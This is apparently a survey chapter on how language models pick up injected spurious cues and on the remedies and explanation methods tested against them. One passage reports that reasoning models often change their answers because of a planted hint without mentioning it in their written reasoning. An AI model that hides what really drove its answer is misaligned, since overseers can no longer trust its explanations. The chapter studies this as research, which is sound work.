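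A simplified model shows why strength is so predictable for probes. Suppose a passage's activations, averaged over all its tokens, are a baseline plus or minus a vector *a* for one feature and plus or minus a vector *b* for the other. A simple probe finds the direction that separates the averages of the two training classes and scores a conflicting text along it:

```
training classes:  +a + b   and   −a − b
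probe direction:   a + b
conflicting text:  a − b
score:             (a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²
```

The probe therefore relies more on whichever feature changes the average activations more, and each feature's strength is the squared length of its vector. A closing sentence has only a few tokens, so it has little effect on the average over a long passage. Fine-tuning can teach the model to attend to those few tokens and ignore the rest, though the author offers this only as a likely explanation.

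The activation difference had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength when measured at the final token, where the model is about to answer, compared with 0.63 when averaged over the passage. Activations at the final token can include information from anywhere in the text. A probe on averaged activations is therefore a poor substitute for fine-tuning in a test with a short inserted cue, because it may badly underestimate how attractive the cue is.

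The ranking of features was fairly stable across models. Probe rankings from Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four other models of up to 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92.

Fine-tuning was also more erratic. When two features had nearly equal strengths, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave almost every text the same label. Such a model has a flip rate of zero and no accuracy gap, so it could look perfectly robust to anyone who didn't check its clean accuracy. For some pairs of features, reversing the correlation also changed which one the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. This is another reason to repeat a test with the cues swapped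 between the labels.

### Naming the intended feature and adding counterexamples

The study also tested ways to make a model learn the weaker feature. The simplest was to name that feature in the fine-tuning prompt, for example by asking the model to judge how many specific figures a passage contained and ignore everything else. This made fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature in most contests. It barely affected probes on averaged activations, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have changed how the model processed it. Experimenters who fine-tune with a prompt should therefore report its wording, because "classify the sentiment of this review" and "answer X or Y" might make a model rely to different degrees on the same spurious "!".

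Counterexamples, meaning texts where the cue conflicts with the intended feature and the label follows the feature, helped with both methods. Their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training data, which is another reason to report counts as well as percentages.

A more systematic remedy was to add training examples from a third cell of the grid, leaving only the fourth empty. In the language example, if the intended feature is code, the training data would also include either English code or Spanish prose. This shifted the model towards the intended feature in nearly every pair, typically by 10 to 20 units of log-odds, and the model then labelled the unseen fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The remedy failed consistently when the competing feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 units, and it hardly helped against leetspeak.

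The LoRA experiments that marked half of one class had the same three-cell structure. The training data contained marked and unmarked texts of one class but only unmarked texts of the other. Marked texts of the other class, the missing cell, would show whether the model follows the mark or the content. The 69% success rate suggests that either is possible, so the aligned test set used in those experiments can't show which one the model follows.

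### Does the training objective matter?

Language models can be adapted with supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on correct answers, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains them on pairs of better and worse answers. The feature-strength study ran some clearly separated feature pairs with both methods, and the same feature in each pair won under both.

The training objective did make a difference in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method called KTO on artificial tasks. Either 10% or 90% of the data had a spurious correlation, and the higher share often, but not always, reduced performance. No method was best on every task. The two preference-based methods, DPO and KTO, could be relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised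 fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

Reliance on cues can also vary under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. *Spurious Tool Use* placed web search cues in factual questions and found that agents' unnecessary searches on mathematics problems rose by as much as 39.2 points on one test set. Programming cues placed in mathematics problems with the same imbalance had almost no effect on the use of Python for one set of factual questions. Because equally strong correlations can produce a shortcut for one task and not another under a single training method, a claim about a method's robustness needs evidence from more than one combination of cue and task.

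### Cues in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether a model can pick up a shortcut through in-context learning, without any training. Their prompts contained four labelled examples. They added a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the examples of one class, then to test texts of the other class. The table gives their results on SST-2.

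| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with added word | Drop with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 points | 48.1 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |

In two control runs, with the addition only in the prompt or only in the test text, accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points, so the disruption to the text could not explain the large drops. The effect was strongest when the cue came at the end and weakest when its position was random. In prompts with eight examples, a cue in just one example did more damage than a cue in half of them. (The word in the main results was "movie", an odd choice for film reviews, where it already occurs naturally.)

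The paper's best-known claim is that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Among the OPT models, the largest had the largest drops, but the trend from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters was irregular, and the much smaller GPT-2 large did worse than any of them. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the claim in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, citing several studies. They suggested that larger models make better use of the examples in a prompt, including any shortcuts in them.

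In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as a review's sentiment and whether it ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop. The labels were "0" and "1", so the prompt did not indicate which feature was intended. When the two features pointed to different labels in a new review, both models generally followed sentiment by a wide margin. The instruction-tuned version tended to follow sentiment even after the researchers added instructions or examples showing that it should use a shallow feature such as punctuation.

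The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues measured how much a cue lowers accuracy, while Si and colleagues measured which feature a model follows more often. A cue can lower accuracy a lot even when the model still follows the intended feature more often. After its largest drop, OPT-13B still got 62% of the conflicting SST-2 texts right, so it followed the sentiment more often than the added sentence. Reliance also depends on the task. On sentence-pair tasks, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned version followed the intended task.

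The problem persisted in newer models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested models trained to reason in writing before they answer. One prompt contained easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, followed by a harder question with the square next to an option that might be wrong. Across the paper's seven kinds of cue, the reasoning models usually switched to the suggested answer in about 10% to 30% of cases, compared with 1% to 5% from ordinary variation.

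When the square changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned its influence only 25% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 35% for Google's Gemini reasoning model and 17% for Alibaba's QwQ. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a less reliable way to detect reliance on a cue than changing the cue and comparing the answers.

Examples in a prompt can also reduce reliance on irrelevant features if they show the right relationship. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, of which study time was the useful one. Without examples, some models gave more weight to irrelevant facts as they reasoned longer. Adding examples that included the true grades made their predictions follow study time more closely and reduced their errors.

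Two results from 2026 suggest that shortcuts in prompts can be weak or absent. In the feature-strength study, in-context learning produced a feature ranking similar to that from fine-tuning, but the margins were about a sixth as large, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely do the task this way. In prompts for Phi-3.5-vision, which accepts images and text, Mateos Salles added coloured patches to the example images and matching tokens to their captions. Matching patches on the test images tended to lower accuracy instead of raising it, so the model had evidently not learned the intended shortcut. This may be weak evidence about text-only prompts, where the cue and the label are both text.

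Prompted models are also harder to score because they write their answers freely instead of choosing from fixed outputs. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models often answered every example in the prompt before they reached the test question, so a program that read only the first line scored the answer to the first example. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average score on held-out cues from 0.596 to 0.546. The scoring rule mattered much more for Llama with marked squares. The original model scored 0.065 if a list of answers counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the researchers excluded only the lists that never reached the test question.

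## Using injected cues to compare remedies and explanation methods

Unlike LoRA and full fine-tuning, discussed in the previous section, some training methods are designed to resist spurious cues. Injecting a cue gives researchers a known problem on which to compare these methods. It also lets them check explanation methods against a known answer. If a model clearly relies on a planted "!", a good explanation should point to it.

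### How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) relies on the fact that spurious correlations tend to vary across environments, while the relation between content and label stays the same.

In its ideal form, IRM divides a model into a representation of the text and a classifier on top, and requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. Checking this directly is impractical, because every change to the representation would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again. Researchers therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises this total:

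```
total = sum over environments of [ error + λ × slope² ]

error = average of −ln(probability the model gives the recorded label)
slope = rate at which the error changes when w moves away from 1
```

The number w multiplies all of the model's log-odds. It stays at 1 throughout training, and the slope only measures whether the error in that environment would fall if the model became slightly more or less confident. A slope of zero means the model's confidence is right for that environment. The penalty weight λ determines how much the slopes count, and when λ is zero, IRM is the same as standard training.

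Suppose there are two balanced labels and every text has a cue, which agrees with the recorded label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The experimenter has also flipped 20% of the labels, so the content agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time in both. For a model that follows one feature with a fixed confidence, the slope is:

```
slope = log-odds × (confidence − actual agreement)
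```

A model that follows the cue with 80% confidence has log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. It is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, so the slopes are 0.139 and −0.139. The table gives totals across both environments for this model and two others.

| Model | Error | Sum of squared slopes | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue with 80% confidence | 1.00 | 0.038 | 4.84 |
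| Follows the content with 80% confidence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gives both labels 50% every time | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The content and the cue give the same error here, so standard training does not favor the content, and in practice the model would use a mixture of the two. With the penalty, relying on the cue gives a much higher loss. The last row shows a risk of a large λ, since a model can also avoid the penalty by making uncertain predictions on every input.

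The penalty depends on the square of the gap between environments. If the cue agreed with the label 79% of the time in one environment and 81% in the other, the squared slopes would be a hundred times smaller, and if the rates were equal, they would be zero. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* varied this gap and found that a small gap was often enough for IRM to start rejecting the cue, although accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

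The environments should also have the same class proportions. Suppose a word is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In a balanced environment, 80% of the reviews containing it are positive. In an environment where 80% of all reviews are positive, the figure is 94%. Because of this difference, IRM would penalise a valid sentiment word.

### IRM on AG News, book reviews and film plots

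*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also compares IRM with standard training in detail. The comparison used AG News, Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, and IMDB plot descriptions labelled as thrillers or romances. Each dataset had a version for each of the three mechanisms described earlier. In the two versions without a hidden common cause, the cue matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half and never in the reversed test set. The version in which the label determined the cue also had 20% label noise. Both methods trained the same linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT, so they differed only in the quantity they minimised.

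The table gives the AG News results. In the ordinary test data, the cue is about as reliable as in training.

| Source of the correlation | Ordinary test, standard training | Ordinary test, IRM | Reversed test, standard training | Reversed test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the colour word | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Selective sampling by length | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

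Across all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, IRM raised accuracy on the reversed test by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowered it on the ordinary test by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The largest and smallest gains were both on the film plots. Reversed accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8% when the label determined which of two words ("pine" or "ash") went into a plot description, but only from 62.2% to 69.1% when a hidden common cause linked the label and the word. Only six of the nine combinations test injected cues, because selective sampling used text length or star ratings and inserted nothing. The ranges are the same for those six.

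The loss on ordinary data is hard to interpret. A model that stops using a fairly reliable cue will lose the accuracy the cue provided, even if it reads the rest of the text as well as before. A clean test set would show whether IRM also made the model worse at reading the rest of the text, but the paper gives clean accuracy only for its actor-name experiment. Unexpectedly, IRM also scored higher on the reversed AG News test than on the ordinary one in the first row. Perhaps the ordinary test labels contained noise too, although the paper mentions noise only in the training data.

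IRM's advantage on AG News also depends on the label noise. With the chosen penalty weight of 100, IRM was 50 points ahead of standard training at 25% noise but 7 points behind without noise. The 38-point gain in the first row was therefore measured on a version of AG News where noise had made the content a less reliable guide to the label. On the other two datasets, IRM did better even without noise, scoring 67.6% against 41.2% for standard training on book reviews and 68.5% against 51.6% on film plots.

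The results for a hidden common cause deserve less confidence. In the appendix table that compares penalty weights, standard training beats IRM on all three datasets, at every noise level and every weight. On AG News at 20% noise, for example, standard training scores 81.4% and IRM 77.0%. This contradicts the main results and the appendix's own text, in which IRM is consistently ahead. The table may contain ordinary test accuracies by mistake, since the figures resemble them. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the first mechanism provides better evidence.

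### Smaller gains when the whole model is trained

Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on text five years earlier. In their task with strings of letters, it worked as intended. The IRM model got 75.4% of the training labels right, about the 75% expected from a model that ignored the added letter, since a quarter of the labels were wrong. It scored 100% on the test where standard training had scored 0%. The model began to rely on the content instead of the added letter when the penalty weight increased partway through training.

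Dranker and colleagues got a less clear-cut result when they fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. The added token matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, as in the later AG News test. They also trained a reference model on the original data, without the token.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time | Token random | Token always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
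| No token in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Standard training with the token | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM with the token | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

The reference model makes it possible to calculate how much of the damage a remedy repairs:

```
share repaired = (remedy − standard training) / (no cue in training − standard training)
```

When the token was always wrong, IRM repaired (83.5 − 79.2) / (88.9 − 79.2) = 44% of the damage. This percentage is more useful for comparing remedies than the gain in points, because a remedy can gain only a few points if the cue did little harm. The AG News experiment has no reference model, so the share repaired is unknown.

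IRM gained 38 points on AG News but only 4 on SNLI, partly because standard training lost less on SNLI, where the sentences predicted the label better than the token did. The AG News experiment had 20% label noise, inserted the colour word many times in each article, and trained only a linear layer. A fully fine-tuned model has many more ways to satisfy IRM's penalty on the training data while still using the cue, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* acknowledges that its results may not carry over to such models.

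Dranker and colleagues found that IRM tended to beat standard training when the cue was common and strong and the training set was large. If any of these conditions failed, IRM was less stable and standard training did better. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, and every one had a token. An experimenter who puts a "!" on 10% of the 6,920 SST-2 sentences should therefore expect much less from IRM, and could infer little from a failure there about how IRM performs on a large dataset.

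They also reported large differences between random seeds when they combined IRM with modern pretrained models. Theory gives some reason to expect this. Kamath (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can miss the invariance it is meant to capture and do worse than standard training on new environments. The method is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. A test of IRM needs at least as many seeds as a test of standard training, and preferably more.

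### Selecting words that leave out the cue

In their punctuation experiment, Chang and colleagues applied the same idea to a model with two parts. A generator selects a few words from a review, and a predictor receives only those words. The usual training method rewards any selection that predicts the label well, so it does not discourage the generator from selecting a comma that happens to do so.

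Chang and colleagues added a second predictor that also knows which environment each review comes from. If the generator selects a comma, this extra knowledge is useful, because the comma is 90% reliable in one environment and 70% in the other. If it selects "masterpiece", the environment should add nothing. They trained the generator to keep the first predictor's error low and also to keep the gap between the two predictors small:

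```
generator's total = error without environment
                    + λ × h(error without environment − error with environment)
```

Here h is an increasing function of the gap. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each text and compared their method with the usual one. The punctuation was uninformative in the validation set and agreed with the label only 20% of the time in the test set.

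| Method | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews in which it selected the punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual word selection | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Invariant word selection | 86.7% | 87.1% | 0% |

A model that followed only the punctuation would have scored about 20% on the test set, so even the usual method must have relied mostly on words. The invariant method had some help, because Chang and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on a validation set in which the punctuation no longer predicted the label, and this favored models that ignored it.

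The comparison left out a third method because the design made it certain to fail. That method is meant to select all the useful evidence in a text, so it would have to select every injected mark. Before comparing remedies, it helps to check whether the cue makes any of them certain to fail.

### Stating the spurious rule in the training prompt

Language models that follow instructions allow a different remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to follow the spurious rule during training, then removed the instruction at test time. The idea is that the instruction already makes the model follow the rule, so training is less likely to build the rule into the model's weights.

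Their sentiment experiment used restaurant reviews with scores from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test data. The cue was a real topic, but the list made it easy to detect, so it falls somewhere between an injected cue and a natural one.

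Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned with each of six instructions, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than normal training followed by a warning in the test prompt. The results are averages over at least ten training runs.

Instructions that described the correlation worked better than ones that told the model to give those reviews higher scores, and naming the category worked better than the vaguer "reviews about ambiance". Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not by itself explain the benefit.

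Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why some instructions work better than others. Applied to a cue, it is:

```
change in reliance ≈ k × (reliance that training rewards
                          − reliance the instruction causes before training)
```

The left-hand side is the change when the instruction is absent, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without it. As a made-up example, suppose training rewards a reliance of 60 points and k is 0.8. If training uses no instruction and reliance starts at zero, it rises by 0.8 × 60 = 48 points. If an instruction already produces 50 points of reliance, only 10 points are left to learn, and 0.8 × 10 = 8 of them carry over to prompts without the instruction.

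This suggests a way to choose an instruction before any training. The experimenter gives each candidate to the model and measures aligned minus reversed accuracy. In the restaurant experiment, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. For the other tasks in the paper, such as avoiding flattery and toxic replies, the correlations were 0.57 to 0.69.

The model can still follow the rule after the remedy. When the test prompt stated the rule again, the model trained with the instruction relied on ambiance more than one trained without it did. A report on this method should therefore include results with and without the instruction in the test prompt.

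### What each remedy needs to know

Remedies use different information, and an injected-cue test can supply all of it, which makes comparisons look fairer than they are. IRM needs environments in which the cue's strength differs, but not a description of the cue. Inoculation prompting needs the description instead. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* lists four other methods that it did not test, including Group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). Group DRO minimises the error on the worst group, so it needs a group label for each example. JTT trains a first model and then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong, on the assumption that these are the exceptions to the cue.

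Group DRO and JTT also need training examples that are exceptions to the link between cue and label, and IRM needs the strength of that link to vary between environments. If every text with a "!" is positive and every text without one is negative, the data contains no exceptions and no variation. The ambiance experiment had a perfect split like this between high and low scores, but inoculation prompting still worked because its information about the cue came from the prompt. A comparison at 100% cue strength would therefore favour inoculation prompting, while one where the strength varies between environments and the prompt doesn't describe the cue would favour IRM.

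For a fair comparison on SST-2, an experimenter could train every method on the same 90% cue, split into environments with strengths of 85% and 95%, and list what each method received beyond the texts and labels. Each method should get the same number of settings to try, with the best chosen on held-out training data. A reference model trained without the cue is needed to calculate the share of the damage each method repaired, and accuracy on the clean test set shows how much the remedy harmed general performance. Without the clean set, a method that makes a model worse at everything can look robust, because its accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples will be close together.

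### Testing whether an explanation finds the cue

The predictor of Chang and colleagues sees only the words that their selector picks, so if the selector leaves out the comma, the prediction doesn't use it. Most explanation methods instead leave the model unchanged and score its input afterwards. If the model relies on a comma and the method gives the comma a low score, the explanation is wrong.

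In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues turned this into a test. After confirming that their models relied on the planted nonsense tokens, as described earlier, they asked each explanation method to rank all the tokens in a text and calculated two measures:

```
precision = share of the planted tokens found in the top k, for a cue of k tokens
rank      = how far down the ranking one has to go to find all of them
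```

If a cue consists of two tokens and a method ranks them first and ninth, precision is 50% and the rank is 9. The rank shows whether a missed token was near the top or far down the list. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, two methods had similar precision for an ordered pair of tokens (56% and 60%), but their average ranks were 13 and 21.

They compared four families of methods, three of which use the gradient. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each of those numbers.

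- The gradient method turns the responses for a token into one score. The usual choices are the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) or its mean.
- Gradient times input multiplies each response by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the results.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty baseline text to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
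- LIME hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

The table shows precision on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM. "One token" is a single planted token, "in context" is a token that determines the label only if another token is present, and "ordered pair" is two tokens whose order determines the label.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
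|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient, mean | 41% | 44% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The best explanation method for one model can be among the worst for another. Gradient length found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of the two-token cues in the LSTM. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its layers have direct connections that skip intermediate steps.

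Small technical choices also had large effects. For example, if the responses for a planted token are 3, −4 and 1, their L2 norm is 5.1 but their mean is zero, so a method that uses the mean would treat the token as irrelevant. This cancellation may explain the poor results in the second row. For integrated gradients on BERT, the precision for ordered pairs was 71% with the mask token as the baseline but only 14% with the padding token. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved when the number of variations rose from 100 to 1,000, especially on longer texts, but gained little beyond that.

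An explanation method that finds a single token may still miss a combination of tokens. Gradient times input had perfect precision for a single token in an LSTM trained on full-length IMDB reviews, but only 35% for a token in context. A single-token cue such as a trailing "!" is therefore an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a method would find a combination such as "7 out of 10".

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple token cues in BERT. It gives only positive scores, so it shows that the model used a token but not which label the token supported. They trained each model only once, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones. Their results were very similar when the planted tokens always contradicted the text's original label.

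The protocol works because the model relies almost entirely on the cue. In an ordinary robustness test, with a "!" at 90% strength, a model may use the mark mainly on borderline sentences. An explanation that ranks "!" first for every sentence would then be wrong too. One solution is to remove the mark from each sentence, measure the shift in log-odds, and check whether the explanation gives "!" higher scores where the shift is larger.

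### Tracing the cue through attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 to find out how actor names affected its predictions. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between token positions. They ran each review with a Bad actor's name and with a random name, then copied one component's activations at a time from the second run into the first. If this changed the prediction a lot, the component was part of the mechanism.

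Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects, with the strongest in the final layer. These heads attended more to the planted names than to random ones and pushed the prediction towards a label. Their information about the name seemed to come from an early layer. To test this account, the researchers took reviews with random names and copied in only this mechanism's activations. That reproduced 57% of the Bad actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

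They then turned the finding into an explanation method, head-based token attribution. It selects the heads that push most strongly towards either label and scores each token as follows:

```
score of token = sum over selected heads of (attention to token × label push)
```

The label push is the change in log-odds that the head would produce if it passed on only that token's information. In an invented example, a head gives 60% of its attention to "Sandler", with a push of −3, and 10% to "excellent", with a push of +2. Multiplying attention by push gives scores of −1.8 and +0.2, so the name effectively determines the model's "negative" prediction.

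Eshuijs and colleagues compared methods on two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the Bad actor and one with a random name. They checked how well each method's scores separated the two kinds of name. Head-based attribution and LIME ranked the planted names above the random ones more reliably than integrated gradients did. Head-based attribution produced the widest gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when nobody knows which names are spurious. It also needs much less computation, since it runs the model once per text, while LIME ran it 3,000 times. The comparison left out gradient length, the most successful method for BERT in the earlier study, so it doesn't show that head-based attribution is the best choice overall.

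The method also leads to a remedy that requires no retraining. Switching off the selected heads gave these accuracies, with the changes in points in brackets:

| Reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.4% (−8.3) | 82.2% (−0.3) | 81.4% (+18.5) |
| Negative | 61.8% (+30.2) | 73.1% (+0.6) | 74.8% (−13.9) |

The average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name (ACAC) fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. Most of the remaining effect was on negative reviews, where the Good actor still lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Later heads can sometimes compensate for those that researchers switch off, so the effect may be harder to remove in larger models.

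Eshuijs and colleagues tested the method only on actor names, and they point out a weakness that matters for punctuation cues. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its prediction for the whole sentence may be stored at the last token. Head-based attribution could then give a high score to a final full stop that has no influence of its own. An experimenter who uses a trailing "!" as the cue could mistake this for reliance on the mark. Scoring the same sentences with the control model, which was trained on randomly placed marks, would show how high a final "!" scores when the mark predicts nothing.

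## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

The model in the worked example scored 90% on clean sentences and 71% on conflicting ones. This drop shows that the marks change the model's answers and that the model would do badly on text where the marks mislead. Sometimes the best possible learner would show the same drop, so a separate argument is needed to conclude, as researchers often do, that the model is not robust and that a better learner would have avoided the problem.

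### An ideal learner can fail too

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and the wording of a text points to the right label 80% of the time while the cue does so 90% of the time. The two are independent given the label, because the insertion procedure places the cue using only the label and a random number. The cue is therefore wrong equally often whether or not the wording is misleading.

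The log-odds from the two pieces of evidence then add together. The wording contributes ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 towards the label it points to, and the cue contributes ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

| Wording points to | Cue points to | Log-odds of "positive" | Best prediction | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 3.58 | Positive | 97% |
| Positive | Negative | −0.81 | Negative | 69% |
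| Negative | Positive | 0.81 | Positive | 69% |
| Negative | Negative | −3.58 | Negative | 97% |

When the cue and the rest of the text disagree, following the cue gives the highest accuracy on data like the training data. An ideal learner therefore scores 80% on the clean set but 0% on a conflicting set, where the cue is always wrong.

Real sentences vary in how clear they are, and the cue would determine an ideal learner's prediction only for the unclear ones. The worked example listed log-odds for 1,000 sentences without a mark. Suppose those scores accurately reflect the wording and each mark had a strength of 90% in training. An ideal learner would then add 2.20 to a sentence's log-odds for "!" and subtract 2.20 for ";".

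| | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the worked example | 95.5% | 71% | 24.5 points |
| Ideal learner | 97.5% | 69% | 28.5 points |

So the model in the example relied on the marks slightly less than the training data justified. Its 24.5-point gap looked like a clear failure only because it was implicitly compared with a learner that ignored the marks.

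To run the same calculation on real results, experimenters can take the log-odds from a reference model trained without the cue, add the cue's log-odds, and count how many answers change. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, which makes the wording look like stronger evidence for the label than it is and understates how much an ideal learner would rely on the cue. Experimenters therefore need to correct the reference model's confidence on held-out data first.

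*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the cue minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it for the same data. A positive value means the model uses the cue more than the evidence warrants.

### A perfect cue leaves the intended feature open

As the cue's strength approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit and eventually outweigh any evidence from the wording. If every sentence labeled positive ends in "!" and every sentence labeled negative ends in ";", "judge the sentiment" and "check the last character" both fit the training labels. If the annotators mislabeled a few sentences, the second rule fits better.

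*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A person would have used shape, but shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the training data gave no way to tell which of these rules was intended.

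In such a case, a conflicting set still shows which of several adequate rules a learning method tends to pick, and this matters a great deal to anyone who plans to use the method. It doesn't show that the model mishandled the evidence.

### When the intended task supplies the standard

The natural reply is that the right answer depends on the task the designer intended, not on the training file. SST-2 labels record how people judged the sentiment of a sentence. The experimenter added the "!" afterwards, so a model that labels a negative sentence positive because of the "!" is wrong, even if the "!" reliably predicted positive labels in the training data.

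This reply is enough for someone deciding whether to use the model. If the texts it will process contain the mark but not the correlation, the model will make avoidable errors, even if an ideal learner would have made them too. The reply is weaker as a criticism of the learning method, because the method was never given the designer's intention. That criticism is fair only if the training data, the prompt or the model's pretraining indicated which feature to use.

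Designers also have to say what they intended, and many do not. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and found four working standards for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could use more than one.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 |
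| Using it causes harm | 80 |
| A person would not use it | 53 |

Only 12 papers used a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. The four standards can conflict. A reader would use "7 out of 10" to judge a review, so the phrase meets the last standard, but a model that depends on it will fail on reviews from sites that don't give ratings. Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold in. No model can do well on every possible distribution, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the data it covers, such as "robust to reviews in which final punctuation is unrelated to the score".

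The ideal-learner defence fails when the wording already determines the label, because the cue then adds no information and an ideal learner would ignore it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that standard training can still produce a model that relies on the cue. They trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number gave the label perfectly, a second agreed with it 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data where the second number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

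The model relied on the unreliable number because it was ten times as large as the perfect one, so a small weight on it had a large effect. Standard training of a linear model on separable data tends towards the rule that separates the classes with the smallest weights. Here, that rule used the large number for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that a rule giving every training example the same margin (how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary) would use only the perfect number. They also designed training objectives that favour equal margins, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. In these cases, the problem was the training method, because a different objective did better on the same data.

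Hermann and colleagues found a similar over-reliance on the shortcut when neither feature was perfectly predictive. In their simulations, the intended feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut less so, but networks could still prefer the shortcut if it was easier to extract from the input. Linear models showed little of this bias. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

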